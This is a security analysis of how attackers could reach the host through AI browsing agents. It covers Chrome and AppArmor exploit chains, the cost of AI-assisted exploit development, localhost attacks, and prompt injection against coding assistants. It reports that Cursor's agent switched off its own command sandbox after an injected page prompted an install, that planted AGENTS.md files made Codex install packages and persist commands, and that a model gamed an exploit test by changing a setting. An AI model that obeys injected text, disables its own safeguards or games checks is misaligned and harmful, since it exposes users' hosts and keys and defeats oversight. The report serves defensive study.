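On 17 March 2026, Issac Davis, a developer building a system to manage groups of AI agents, made a much stronger claim. *Your AI Browser Agent Is an Exploit Trigger* (Davis, 2026) described an attack that starts with a hostile page, escapes Chrome's sandbox through CVE-2026-3909 and then the container through CrackArmor, a newly published set of flaws in AppArmor. The attacker would then control the host and have every password, cookie and access key that the agents had stored there. Davis wrote that this chain was "now live in the wild" and that both halves were "confirmed exploited".

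Both disclosures were only days old. Google had found two Chrome zero-days on 10 March, and the security company Qualys had published CrackArmor on 12 March. The table lists the steps such a chain would need and the evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent opens a hostile page | Several studies have steered agents to a chosen address |
| The page runs code in the renderer | CVE-2026-3910 allows this, and Google knew of an exploit in use |
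| The code leaves the browser sandbox | Google knew of an exploit for CVE-2026-3909, but nobody has confirmed that it allows an escape |
| The code leaves the container | Ubuntu calls an escape with CrackArmor theoretical |

Davis's account of the Chrome flaws is inconsistent. In the post, Davis first describes both as ways to run code *inside* the browser sandbox, but later labels CVE-2026-3909 a sandbox escape in the attack diagram.

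The official records don't confirm Davis's claim. The National Vulnerability Database (2026), a US government catalogue, describes CVE-2026-3909 as a flaw in the graphics library Skia that lets a crafted page access memory outside the proper bounds. The record doesn't mention a compromised renderer or a possible sandbox escape, although records for other Skia flaws, such as CVE-2026-7923, mention both. The catalogue's analysts also scored the flaw's scope as "unchanged", meaning that the damage stays within the flawed component. They did so on 13 March, when little was public, so the score is weak evidence about what attackers had done.

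The other flaw, CVE-2026-3910, is in V8. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-3910 Detail* describes an attacker running code "inside a sandbox", which gives the attacker control of the renderer at most.

The two flaws could still have formed the first half of a chain, in which an attacker used the V8 flaw to take over the renderer and the Skia flaw to get out of it. Google discovered both on the same day and, according to The Hacker News (2026), knew of exploits for both in the wild. But Google gave no details of the attacks or attackers when it announced the fixes, so the chain remains a guess, and there is no sign that the targets were AI agents.

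An attacker wouldn't have needed CVE-2026-3909 against an agent that ran its browser with --no-sandbox. The V8 flaw, perhaps with a V8 sandbox bypass, would have let the attacker run code directly in the container. Davis's chain therefore includes a step that an attacker wouldn't need against many real deployments.

Operators can confirm that they have both fixes by checking for Chrome 146.0.7680.80 or later. The National Vulnerability Database's description of the Skia flaw gives 146.0.7680.75 as the first fixed version, but the same record lists all versions before 146.0.7680.80 as affected. A copy of Google's release notice in Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 03 12* (2026) lists only the V8 flaw, which suggests that the Skia fix came slightly later.

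### Could CrackArmor open the container?

CrackArmor consists of nine flaws. The central one is a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Administrators can load, replace or remove AppArmor profiles by writing to special Linux files. Any user can open these files, because the kernel checks for administrator rights only when a program writes to them. An ordinary user can open one and get a privileged program to do the writing, as Qualys did with su, the standard Linux command for switching accounts.

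An attacker who controls AppArmor's profiles can remove a service's protection, block administrators from logging in, or lift Ubuntu's limits on user namespaces. The most serious consequence comes from memory errors in the kernel code that handles profiles. Qualys triggered these errors by loading malicious profiles and went from an ordinary account to root on Ubuntu 24.04.3 and Debian 13.1. Qualys also became root through sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator, but only on a machine with the Postfix mail server, which Ubuntu no longer installs by default.

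All of these demonstrations started from a local user account, and the technical advisory doesn't describe or test a container escape.

An attacker using a web page must escape the browser sandbox before they have anything like a local account. Even then, the method that uses su may fail, because su asks for a password. Ubuntu points out that system accounts without a password can't use it, and a browser on a server will often run under such an account. A browser on a laptop runs under the laptop owner's account, which normally has a password, but the attacker would have to know it.

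An attacker who controls a container's image may also be able to exploit the kernel flaws without help from a privileged program, according to Ubuntu. This could in theory lead to a container escape, but nobody had demonstrated one when Ubuntu published its assessment. Stanescu (2026) said the same for Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, in *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* on the day of the disclosure. Ubuntu later added identifiers for all the flaws to its page but kept this wording.

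Saeed Abbasi of Qualys made a stronger claim in the company's announcement, writing that the flaws let ordinary users "break container isolation". But its part about breakouts describes only a bypass of Ubuntu's limits on user namespaces, which isn't an escape by itself. CrackArmor also includes kernel flaws that might complete an escape, but the announcement doesn't describe them being used that way.

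According to later messages on a public security mailing list, the team that assigns identifiers to Linux flaws had left seven of the nine without their own because it thought exploiting them required elevated rights. Qualys (2026) objected that some containers may manage their own AppArmor profiles, so an attacker inside one could write to the special files directly.

AppArmor's maintainer, John Johansen (2026), agreed that this was possible under certain conditions. A privileged program must first create a separate set of AppArmor profiles and link it to the container. The container managers Incus and LXD can do this. Root inside the container can then load profiles and attack the kernel. Johansen also named a setting that stops root in a container from loading profiles, which operators can use until they install the new kernel and reboot. By 1 April, all nine flaws had identifiers.

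An attacker who arrived through a web page would therefore need root rights inside a container with this unusual arrangement. Playwright's Docker image already runs the browser as root, so the attacker wouldn't have to gain those rights separately, but Johansen doesn't include Docker among the programs that create the arrangement.

LinuxSecurity, a news site, found no public evidence of widespread exploitation of CrackArmor. A few isolated attacks remain possible, but the finding contradicts Davis's statement that both halves were confirmed to have been used by attackers. Such use had been confirmed only for the individual flaws in the Chrome half.

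Davis's recommendations would be useful whether or not the claim is true, because they would also help against other exploit chains. They include giving each agent its own browser profile, limiting network access and using stronger isolation than an ordinary container.

### Has anyone completed the whole chain?

Li and Wang, Qualys, and Ubuntu report no real attack in which a web page took over an agent's browser, escaped its sandbox and the container, and reached the host. Davis claims that such an attack was under way but names no victim and links to no incident report. The four cases Li and Wang describe all come from their own tests, although they say they based their five stages on "post-incident analysis of real-world cases".

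Researchers have demonstrated each part of the chain separately. Li and Wang went from a web page to a server where the browser sandbox was off. Project Zero started with code already running in a renderer and reached the kernel. Im started inside a container and reached the host using the kernel flaw Copy Fail. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an exploit for another kernel flaw, CVE-2026-23111, gains root and breaks out of a container's namespace.

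An attacker could combine these parts against a badly maintained server. Suppose that in late May 2026 a company ran Chrome 122 with --no-sandbox in a Kubernetes container, on a host that still had the Copy Fail flaw. An attacker could have used an N-day like the one in case 4 to get into the container, then tried to get out with Copy Fail, all without a zero-day. The attack might have failed, because Im's escape worked only once Kubernetes started another program in the container, and an exploit that works in a test often needs changes before it works elsewhere.

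An attacker would find it much harder to assemble a chain against an updated browser with its sandbox on, running in a container on an updated host, because at least some of the steps would need new flaws. A single new kernel flaw like the one Project Zero used might replace two of those steps.

The lack of confirmed attacks is only moderately reassuring, because operators might not notice one. Li and Wang observe that browsers don't produce the structured security logs that companies expect from other server software, which makes an attack hard to detect as it happens and hard to reconstruct afterwards. A company that did find one might also keep the details private.

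## What does an exploit chain cost an attacker, and has AI lowered the cost?

Cost may be another reason nobody has confirmed an attack through the whole chain. An attacker needs zero-days to exploit an updated browser, and has to find or buy them. N-days are enough for an outdated browser, so the main cost there is turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Almost all published prices are for zero-days.

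### What buyers pay for zero-days

Google pays researchers up to $250,000 for reporting a full exploit chain that takes over Chrome's browser process, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* mentions awards of $250,000 for full chains, out of more than $3.7 million that Google paid for Chrome flaws that year.

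Brokers, who resell exploits mainly to governments and their contractors, advertise much higher prices. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days in its 2024 price list, according to 9to5Mac, and hundreds of thousands of dollars for a sandbox escape alone, according to SecurityWeek. A new broker in the United Arab Emirates offered up to $5 million, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

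These figures are poor measures of what a chain costs to build. They are maximums, and Crowdfense considers only exploits that fully work, so the seller bears the cost of every failed attempt. A broker's customers also pay for secrecy, since an exploit loses most of its value once Google knows about the flaw. According to ForkLog, faster updates have shortened the useful life of exploits and increased brokers' risks. Brokers may also pay more than they list. SecurityWeek reported that the head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker, said of earlier lists that his rivals were probably offering more than they published.

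The prices for Chrome chains also don't reflect what an attacker needs against a typical server that runs a browsing agent. The attacker may need a container escape, which a Chrome chain doesn't include. Or the browser sandbox may be switched off, in which case the attacker needs much less than a full chain.

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that, after a surge in AI-assisted reports, Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500 and began phasing out some bonuses for showing that a flaw was exploitable. Some rewards are now a tenth of what they were, but a full chain still earns up to $250,000. The changes suggest that AI has made single flaws much easier to find but hasn't yet made full chains common.

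### A new chain in three months

The security company Calif built much of an exploit chain in 2026 with help from Claude, Gemini and Codex. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three people working part-time used three vulnerabilities to get from a web page to control of the renderer, and two more to get from there into the GPU process. They found the first vulnerability in March and had a reliable exploit in the first week of June. Google paid them $117,000 in total.

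Calif demonstrated the full chain only on Windows. On Linux, where it says the defences are harder to defeat, it demonstrated only the attack on the GPU process. Neither demonstration went beyond the GPU process, which is normally sandboxed too, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to reach the host.

Calif estimates that a leading security firm would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work to get the same result. No second team tried the task without AI, so this is an informed guess. But the researcher who found the flaws had almost no experience with browsers, which supports the claim that AI made a large difference.

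The researchers chose what information to give the models and checked the flaws the models suggested. Claude, along with Codex, did most of the repetitive work of making the exploit reliable. Claude got stuck when moving the exploit from V8's test program to the real browser, until a researcher gave it one short hint.

The cost may be far below brokers' prices. If each person worked half-time and cost $15,000 a month (both numbers are invented), the labour came to roughly $67,500. However, teams that spend three months on Chrome and fail rarely publish their work, so the average cost per successful chain is probably higher once failures are counted.

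Chrome's defences account for much of that cost. In another test, Calif had Claude attack Ladybird, a young browser engine for which Calif knew of no published exploits, and got a working exploit within a few hours. Someone else had reported the same flaw a few days earlier, but the fix was incomplete.

### An old browser for a few thousand dollars

Less information is available about the price of N-day exploits. The closest thing to a public price is the $10,000 that Google's v8CTF contest pays for the first working exploit against the current version of V8. The contest accepts flaws that are already public. An exploit for a year-old browser should usually be cheaper, because the attacker has many more flaws to choose from.

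Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) gives a first-hand account of the cost. A researcher at the company targeted the chat program Discord because it came with Chrome 138, nine major versions behind, and ran its main window without a browser sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly all the technical work over about a week. It used 2.3 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which cost $2,283. The researcher also spent about 20 hours supervising and valued that time at $4,000, bringing the total to $6,283.

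Claude used most of the tokens looking for a usable flaw. It tried 27 approaches that failed before the researcher picked a V8 flaw for it, and later a published V8 sandbox bypass. When left alone, Claude repeated failed ideas and guessed at facts it could have checked. At one point, it met the goal only by changing a setting so that no exploit was needed. The researcher had published attacks on programs like Discord before, and someone without that experience might have spent far more or given up. Even with a public fix available, neither Claude nor the researcher could work out how to exploit CVE-2026-3910, the V8 flaw in Davis's supposed chain.

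According to Hacktron's technical notes, the test ran Chrome 138 with --no-sandbox on a Mac, so it doesn't show that Claude could have escaped a browser sandbox. To attack real Discord users, someone would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

A browsing agent can lack both protections. It routinely opens untrusted pages, so an attacker doesn't need a flaw in a trusted website, and Playwright leaves the browser sandbox off by default. Running an old browser this way recreates the conditions of the test, except that the server probably runs Linux, so the exploit would need adapting.

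### How often do models succeed?

Two benchmarks from May 2026 give success rates for V8 exploits, though neither includes Chrome's browser sandbox.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known V8 flaws with their fixes and left V8's own defences on. Each model had three attempts per flaw. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41. Its attempts cost $204 each on average, so all of them together cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw exploited. The eight public models managed only one such exploit between them, which GPT-5.5 achieved using OpenAI's own coding program in a run that cost $17.80.

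*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models two hours and an input that triggered each flaw, but withheld the fix. The researchers first switched off standard defences such as the V8 sandbox, then turned them on and repeated the tasks in which the models had succeeded. The team included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Model | V8 flaws exploited (of 185), defences off | Defences on | Linux kernel flaws exploited (of 193), defences off | Defences on |
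|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 38 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 3 | 22 | 8 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but the remaining ones were cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, including failures.

An ordinary customer couldn't have obtained these results simply by asking, because the researchers had special access with safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. However, they used their normal instructions for this test, whereas an attacker would try to disguise the request. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, exploited no V8 flaws in either benchmark. Newer models have probably improved on all these scores.

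### From public fix to working exploit

An attacker can often find a flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. *CyberBinGym* (2026) estimates that experts with only the compiled program have traditionally needed days or weeks to find the flaw this way and write an exploit. Chromium publishes its source code, which makes the comparison easier.

AI agents can now do the first part of this work, triggering a flaw, within an hour. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), the best configuration triggered 56 of 100 known Linux kernel flaws at an average cost of $4, and every successful run finished in under an hour. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that produced proofs of concept for 58% of its test vulnerabilities, taking 26 minutes and costing 9 cents each on average. But triggering a flaw is much easier than using it to take control. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of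 the 41 V8 flaws but did not use any of them to run its own code.

Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* describes the best recent evidence from real attacks, an exploit kit called BlueMoon (a packaged chain that different attackers can reuse). BlueMoon combines two of the V8 flaws that attackers exploited in 2026, CVE-2026-85046 and CVE-2026-87491, with a Windows kernel flaw that lets the attacker escape the browser sandbox. Chromium's developers added the fix for the first V8 flaw to the public source code on 7 August. Proofpoint saw the first attack on 28 August, but the fix did not reach the stable version of Chrome until 3 September, so even people who installed every update immediately were exposed for the six days in between. CyberInsider reports that Volexity, another security company, independently documented the attacks.

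Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked from the public fixes, perhaps with AI. The code contained long comments on earlier failed attempts and a reference to a handover document of the kind that AI agents use between sessions. It also mentioned the v8CTF contest, possibly because the developer had told a model that the work was for it. None of this proves that AI was involved. The Windows part also seems to date from 2025, so the three weeks probably cover only the V8 exploits.

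All the BlueMoon attacks that Proofpoint describes targeted people, who received links by email. The Windows flaw wouldn't work on a Linux server, but the attacker wouldn't need a replacement if the browser sandbox there was off. They would only have to adapt the V8 exploits and write new code to run afterwards.

### Has AI made repair faster too?

The same tools help Google find flaws before attackers do, as the record number of fixes in Chrome 149 and 150 suggests. Google's internal tools now also explain reported bugs and suggest fixes, according to SecurityWeek. In an emergency, Google can release a fix within days. It took two days for CVE-2026-2441, according to VPNCentral's *PoC Released for Critical Chrome CVE-2026-2441 Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild*. The first V8 fix in the BlueMoon case took 27 days to reach users, presumably because nobody knew at first that it was urgent.

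Over time, this work could make Chrome zero-days scarcer and more expensive, if Google removes old flaws faster than new code adds more. But each fix also creates a potential N-day, so an attacker has more flaws to choose from when targeting a browser that is six months out of date.

Smaller projects may not keep up with the flaws that AI helps researchers find. The Internet Bug Bounty, a reward programme for flaws in widely used software, stopped accepting reports for a time because AI-assisted research had produced too many. An agent's host depends on a lot of software besides Chrome, and Google doesn't maintain most of it.

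### Which attackers can afford which part?

| Browser | What the attacker needs | Who could plausibly afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated, browser sandbox off | A published renderer flaw, often with a V8 sandbox bypass | One skilled person with a few thousand dollars |
| Outdated, browser sandbox on | The same, plus a published sandbox escape | A small expert team |
| Updated, browser sandbox on | New flaws for every stage | Governments, spyware companies and their customers |

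The first row is based on Hacktron's test. An attacker who finds a public exploit for the right version may pay almost nothing. The second row is less certain. Hacktron's researcher thought the same method could produce a sandbox escape but ran out of patience. Calif's team needed months to get as far as the GPU process, though it was working with new flaws.

Known attacks support the third row. Microsoft reported that a North Korean group combined a V8 zero-day with a Windows kernel flaw in 2024. Security Point Break's *Chrome Zero-Day Used to Drop Memento Labs’ Spyware* (2025) links a commercial spyware company to another escape from Chrome's sandbox on Windows. Calif's experience suggests that small teams may soon be able to build such chains too.

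If the browser runs in a container, the attacker must also escape the container to reach the host. This may add little to the cost if a published exploit, such as the one for Copy Fail, still works, but it adds much more if the attacker needs a new kernel flaw.

Attackers don't always have to pay for development themselves. At least four espionage groups were using BlueMoon within days of its first appearance, and Proofpoint expects it to reach financially motivated criminals as more browsers receive the fixes. Those criminals could then use its working V8 exploits against any agent whose browser still lacked the September updates.

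## Which routes to the host need no browser exploit?

An attacker may be able to reach the host without a browser exploit. Even an updated browser with its sandbox on may let a page send messages to other programs on the same machine. The agent also passes the page's text to a model that may be able to run commands. If one of those programs acts on the page's message, or the model follows instructions in the page's text, the attacker's command runs outside the browser and its sandbox.

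### Programs that trust their own machine

Many developer tools run a small server on the user's computer. The server often listens only on the loopback address (localhost), which a computer uses to send network traffic to itself. Other computers can't connect to the server directly, so its developers may not require a password. But a browser on the same computer can connect to it, and the browser runs scripts from untrusted web pages.

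In June, Microsoft (2026) demonstrated an attack of this kind, which it named AutoJack, against AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building groups of AI agents. AutoGen Studio can start tool programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. It accepted requests to start these programs through a WebSocket, a lasting connection that lets a page and a server exchange messages.

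AutoJack combined three weaknesses. AutoGen Studio relied on a rule that only pages with a localhost address could connect, but Microsoft found that a page in an agent's browser on the same machine got past it. The login system skipped MCP connections because its developers expected the code that handled them to check logins, but that code didn't. The connection request contained the command to run, and AutoGen Studio had no list of permitted programs.

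For the demonstration, the researchers ran AutoGen Studio and a web-summarising agent on one computer and gave the agent the address of their page. Within seconds of the agent opening the page, AutoGen Studio started the Windows calculator under the developer's account. The calculator is a common harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. A planted link could also have led the agent to the page.

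Microsoft doesn't fully explain the first weakness, because it leaves out why its page passed the check. Browsers label a WebSocket request with the address of the site whose page made it, so a page from the attacker's site should fail the check whether a person or an agent opens it. The researchers may have served the page from the same computer, or AutoGen Studio may not have applied the check to WebSockets. In the second case, a developer who opened the page in an ordinary browser would have been exposed too.

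AutoGen's developers fixed the flaw before Microsoft published its account, and Microsoft reported no real attacks. The new code keeps the command on the server and requires a login. People usually install Python programs from PyPI, a public library. The stable version of AutoGen there, 0.4.2.2, does not contain the vulnerable code, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Microsoft, which inspected the stable version, says the code was never in a PyPI release. The standard installation command skips pre-releases, so few people are likely to have these two. Those who did had to get the fixed code from GitHub, because PyPI had no fixed version at the time.

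The agent program OpenClaw had a similar flaw and far more users. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes how a researcher at the security company took over a computer through a single visit to a hostile web page. Users manage OpenClaw from a control page in the browser, and the control page connects to a local server called the gateway. A link could give the control page a new gateway address, and the control page would immediately connect to that address and send its access token. The hostile page opened such a link to obtain the token.

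An attacker elsewhere on the internet couldn't directly reach a gateway that listened only on the user's computer, but the hostile page could, because the page was running in the user's browser and the gateway didn't check which site a WebSocket connection came from. The token gave the page an administrator's rights over the agent. The page turned off the prompts that ask the user to approve dangerous commands, told OpenClaw to run commands on the host instead of in a container, and then ran one. The attack didn't need a flaw in the container, since anyone with the token could change the setting that made commands run inside it.

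In depthfirst's attack, the user opens the malicious page in their own browser. The same page might work when an agent opens it, if the user has attached OpenClaw to their signed-in Chrome and OpenClaw's control page keeps its token in that browser. The malicious page presumably couldn't get the token if the agent used a separate, agent-only profile.

OpenClaw now asks the user before it connects to a new gateway. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25253* lists versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. But Positive Technologies' *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-32025* describes a related flaw that remained until version 2026.2.25. A hostile page could keep guessing the password of a gateway on the same machine, and would succeed if the password was weak.

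Other developer tools have had the same flaw. According to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), extensions that connect Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to code editors ran a local server without authentication, so a malicious website could connect to it and potentially run commands. Anthropic has fixed this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports that OX Security found a way to steal a developer's files through Live Server, a preview extension with over 72 million downloads. In February 2026, OX said the flaw was still unpatched and the maintainers hadn't replied to its 2025 report.

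All of these programs treated a connection from the same machine as if the user had made it. That was already unsafe when only people opened web pages, and browsing agents add to the danger, especially on developers' computers, where such programs are often running. The programs can guard against this by authenticating every connection, checking which site it comes from and limiting what it can start.

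Microsoft also recommends running the agent's browser under a different user account, or in a container or virtual machine. A different account wouldn't prevent the connection, because all accounts on a machine normally share its loopback address, but it could limit the damage if the vulnerable service also ran under that account. A container normally has its own loopback address, so a page opened inside it can't reach services that listen only on the host's. The page can still try to reach anything running in the same container, unless network rules block local addresses.

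### Open debugging ports

In some setups, Chromium listens on a network port for commands sent through its debugging protocol, which doesn't itself require a password. Anyone who can connect to the port can read the open pages, use the signed-in accounts and possibly make the browser open files from the disk. On a laptop, this access may be all the attacker wants, even though it falls short of full control of the host.

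Chrome normally refuses debugging connections from a web page's script, so the greater danger comes from other programs and other machines. An operator may open the debugging port to a network so that an agent on another server can use the browser. Everyone else on that network can then use the browser unless a firewall or a login blocks them.

Software that passes commands to the browser can reopen access that the operator thought was closed. NVD's *CVE-2026-28468* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenClaw. The server that connected the agent to its "sandbox browser" accepted requests without authentication, so an attacker on the same machine could list the open tabs and obtain WebSocket addresses. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw. The record classes the attack as local, so the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine or send requests from it.

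### Browsers inside coding assistants

Some coding assistants include a browser so the agent can preview the web application it is building or read documentation. In October 2026, Forever Security published descriptions of flaws in five of these assistants. The company sells software for monitoring AI agents, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, considers the technical details well documented.

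Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes two attacks that start from a web page and three that start from a file on the user's computer. The table shows the status at the end of October.

| Product | Attack starts from | Result | Maker's response to Forever | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Web page and one key press | Program runs on the computer | No reply | Fixed on 1 October |
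| GitHub Copilot | Web page | False address displayed, no access to the host | Fixed before Forever reported it | Fixed on 13 October in version 1.1.29 |
| OpenAI Codex | Local file and one click | Page reads files across the disk | No reply | Not fixed |
| Microsoft VS Code | Local file and one click | Page reads files across the disk | Declined the report | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Local file and one click | Page reads files across the disk | Declined the report | Probably fixed in August |

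Only the Cursor attack let a web page run a program on the host. Cursor's browser let any page put content directly in the box where the user writes to the agent. Forever's page used this to show a harmless-looking button labelled "Start setup", with instructions for the agent hidden behind it. The agent turned these into an installation command and asked the user to approve it, which took one press of Enter. Cursor's command sandbox blocked the installation, but the agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The package it installed opened the calculator. The attack didn't work every time, and its success depended on the model.

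The Copilot flaw was much less serious. A page could report a false address to Copilot, so a fake sign-in form appeared under "github.com/login". The agent received the same false address. An attacker could have used this to steal a password, but not to run code or read files.

The other three attacks begin when a developer downloads a project containing a malicious HTML file and asks the assistant to set up the project. The assistant offers a link to the file, and the developer clicks it. Ordinary browsers stop a local page from reading the user's other files, but Codex did not. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited the page to its project folder but didn't apply the limit to web workers, scripts that a page runs in the background. On a Mac, the attack located files by reading the hidden index files that the system creates in folders the user has opened. In Forever's test, it collected SSH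 keys (which give access to other servers) and access tokens, and sent them out.

Microsoft declined the VS Code report because the user must first agree to trust the project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever objects that the assistants are unusable without this agreement, so everyone gives it, and the prompt "provides zero protection". Weizman's argument is persuasive for this flaw, because trusting one folder evidently isn't meant to expose the whole disk. VS Code tries to keep a page inside its project folder even after the user trusts the project.

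Anthropic declined Forever's report on the same grounds but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Noma's report was probably about the flaw it calls SneakPeek, which Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes. Claude Desktop's preview blocked scripts in small HTML files but not in those larger than 256 KB, which it opened in a different way. The user didn't have to click a link, because the preview opened automatically when they asked Claude to review the file. Noma got around Anthropic's first fix with a web worker, a feature that Forever had also used.

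Anthropic fixed SneakPeek in version 1.30096.1, and Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the fix to August. But Cornelißen notes that neither Forever nor Anthropic has said which version, if any, fixed the flaw Forever reported. Cornelißen also checked the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 and Codex 0.166.0, both from late October, and found no matching fix.

### When the model runs the attacker's command

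The Cursor attack worked partly because the agent could run commands as well as browse. If injected text causes a model with a shell tool to request the attacker's command, the agent program runs it, often with the user's permissions. The attacker then gets the same result as from a browser exploit combined with a sandbox escape.

Suppose the first supplier's page says that its price list for cardboard boxes requires a special viewer and gives a command to install it. An agent that can only browse might waste time looking for the viewer or open another hostile page. An agent with a shell might install the attacker's program on the host. An agent with a file tool but no shell could still read a file of access keys or change a script that another program runs later.

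Published attacks also show that what an attacker can do depends on the tools available to the agent. Trail of Bits used hostile pages to spread false information and leak data between websites in several AI browsers, but this doesn't amount to control of the host. Oasis Security found that a specially written link could make Claude Desktop follow an attacker's instructions without the user pressing send. The attacker could steal an earlier conversation on a default installation, and could run code if the user had installed extensions with access to the computer. The instructions were in the link rather than in the text of a page, so someone had to click it first. Anthropic had patched the flaw by mid-July, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* (2026).

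A tool can be dangerous even if it isn't meant to run commands. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution* reports that the security company Koi found command-injection flaws in Claude Desktop's official extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. These flaws occur when a program inserts outside text into a command without making sure that the system treats it only as data. A model that passes along seemingly harmless text may therefore run the attacker's code. Version 0.1.9 of the extensions fixed the flaws.

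A website can also leave instructions on the disk for an agent to read later. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes attacks with AGENTS.md, a file developers use to instruct coding agents. A website can save a file with this name in the Downloads folder without asking the user. If the user has worked with Codex in that folder before and opens it there again, Codex may treat the file as trusted guidance.

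Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, where its software stopped the attack. In the company's own tests, Codex installed the package named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Codex also changed its settings so that every later session on the computer would run the attacker's command. A different file made Claude Code send its requests and the user's login token to an attacker's server in about half of the tests, and the researchers ran code within the same session in about a fifth. These rates apply only after someone starts the agent in a folder containing the malicious file, and nobody knows whether the customer's file came from a website.

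Injected text can similarly reach servers. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee Security hid instructions in public bug reports on GitHub, where some projects use agents to read new reports automatically. The instructions could make Claude Code run code on the machine handling the job, which might hold tokens for changing the project. The makers of the affected tools have issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public projects.

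A sandbox around the shell tool limits what an injected command can do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, in a typical project, Codex's default settings let commands change files only in the project folder and block their network access. Commands can still read most of the user's files, including any that contain access keys, because programming tools need files from all over the disk. The network block stops a command from uploading the keys directly. But if the agent also has a browser outside this sandbox, injected text might lead the model to open a web address that contains a key.

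OpenAI also describes how a harmful change could take effect outside the sandbox. An agent could alter the project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the altered copy will run with the editor's permissions.

The sandbox is even weaker if the agent can turn it off, as Cursor's agent did. Asking the user to approve a command helps only if the user understands it.

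### Attacking the browser service directly

Some flaws in browsing software don't depend on the pages it opens. OSV's *CVE-2026-57572* (2026) describes one in Crawl4AI, an open-source program that collects web pages for language models. Operators can run it in a Docker container and send it requests through an API. Before version 0.9.0, a request could include extra options for starting Chromium, and an attacker could use these to make Chromium start any program in place of one of its own helper processes.

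Crawl4AI's API didn't require a login by default, so anyone who could reach it could run commands with a single request. The attacker didn't need a hostile page, prompt injection or a flaw in Chromium, so filtering the addresses Crawl4AI visits or the text it returns wouldn't have stopped the attack. Operators need to install version 0.9.0 or later, and they can reduce the risk from similar flaws by requiring a login and keeping the API off public networks.

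The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, but the attacker's command runs as the container's user, so reaching the host would still take a container escape.

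## Which isolation designs limit the damage, and at what cost?

Isolation limits the damage if an attacker exploits a new flaw or the model runs an attacker's command, neither of which an operator can predict. The operator can put a stronger boundary around the browser, turn off features the agent doesn't need, and keep valuable data and connections out of the browser's reach.

### Four places to run the browser

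The table compares four designs, assuming that the attacker has already escaped the browser sandbox or found it switched off.

| Design | Kernel that receives the attacker's system calls | What must still fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host kernel or the container's configuration | Very little speed |
| Container under gVisor | gVisor's own substitute | gVisor, then the host kernel | Slow file operations |
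| MicroVM | A separate guest kernel | Usually the guest kernel, then the software running the VM | A guest operating system for each VM |
| Remote browser | The remote machine's | The network or software that connects it to other machines | A delay on every command |

An ordinary container adds the least overhead of these designs, but it shares the host's kernel. Careful settings still make an escape harder. The example container in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* has no Linux capabilities, a non-root user, a read-only file system and no direct network connection. It also stops programs from gaining extra privileges when they start. That setting would disable Chromium's old privileged sandbox helper, so Chromium needs user namespaces for its sandbox in this container.

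gVisor runs as a program on the host and intercepts the container's system calls. It carries out most of them with its own code, so many flaws in the Linux kernel are out of reach. An attacker would first have to exploit gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the host kernel.

Computation runs at almost full speed under gVisor. Anthropic estimates that simple system calls take about twice as long, and that work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. These figures aren't specific to browsers, and Anthropic doesn't describe the tests behind them. Running a supplier's scripts is mostly computation, but starting Chromium involves many files, so short sessions will probably slow down more than long ones. Chromium's sandbox also relies on namespaces and seccomp, which gVisor has to imitate, so the operator should check that the sandbox still starts.

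In a microVM, an attacker who uses a kernel flaw to defeat both the browser sandbox and a container controls only the guest virtual machine. To reach the host, they also need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, leaves out most of these devices so that attackers have less code to exploit. Anthropic cautions that a VM isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the VM's security depends on the hypervisor and the remaining device code.

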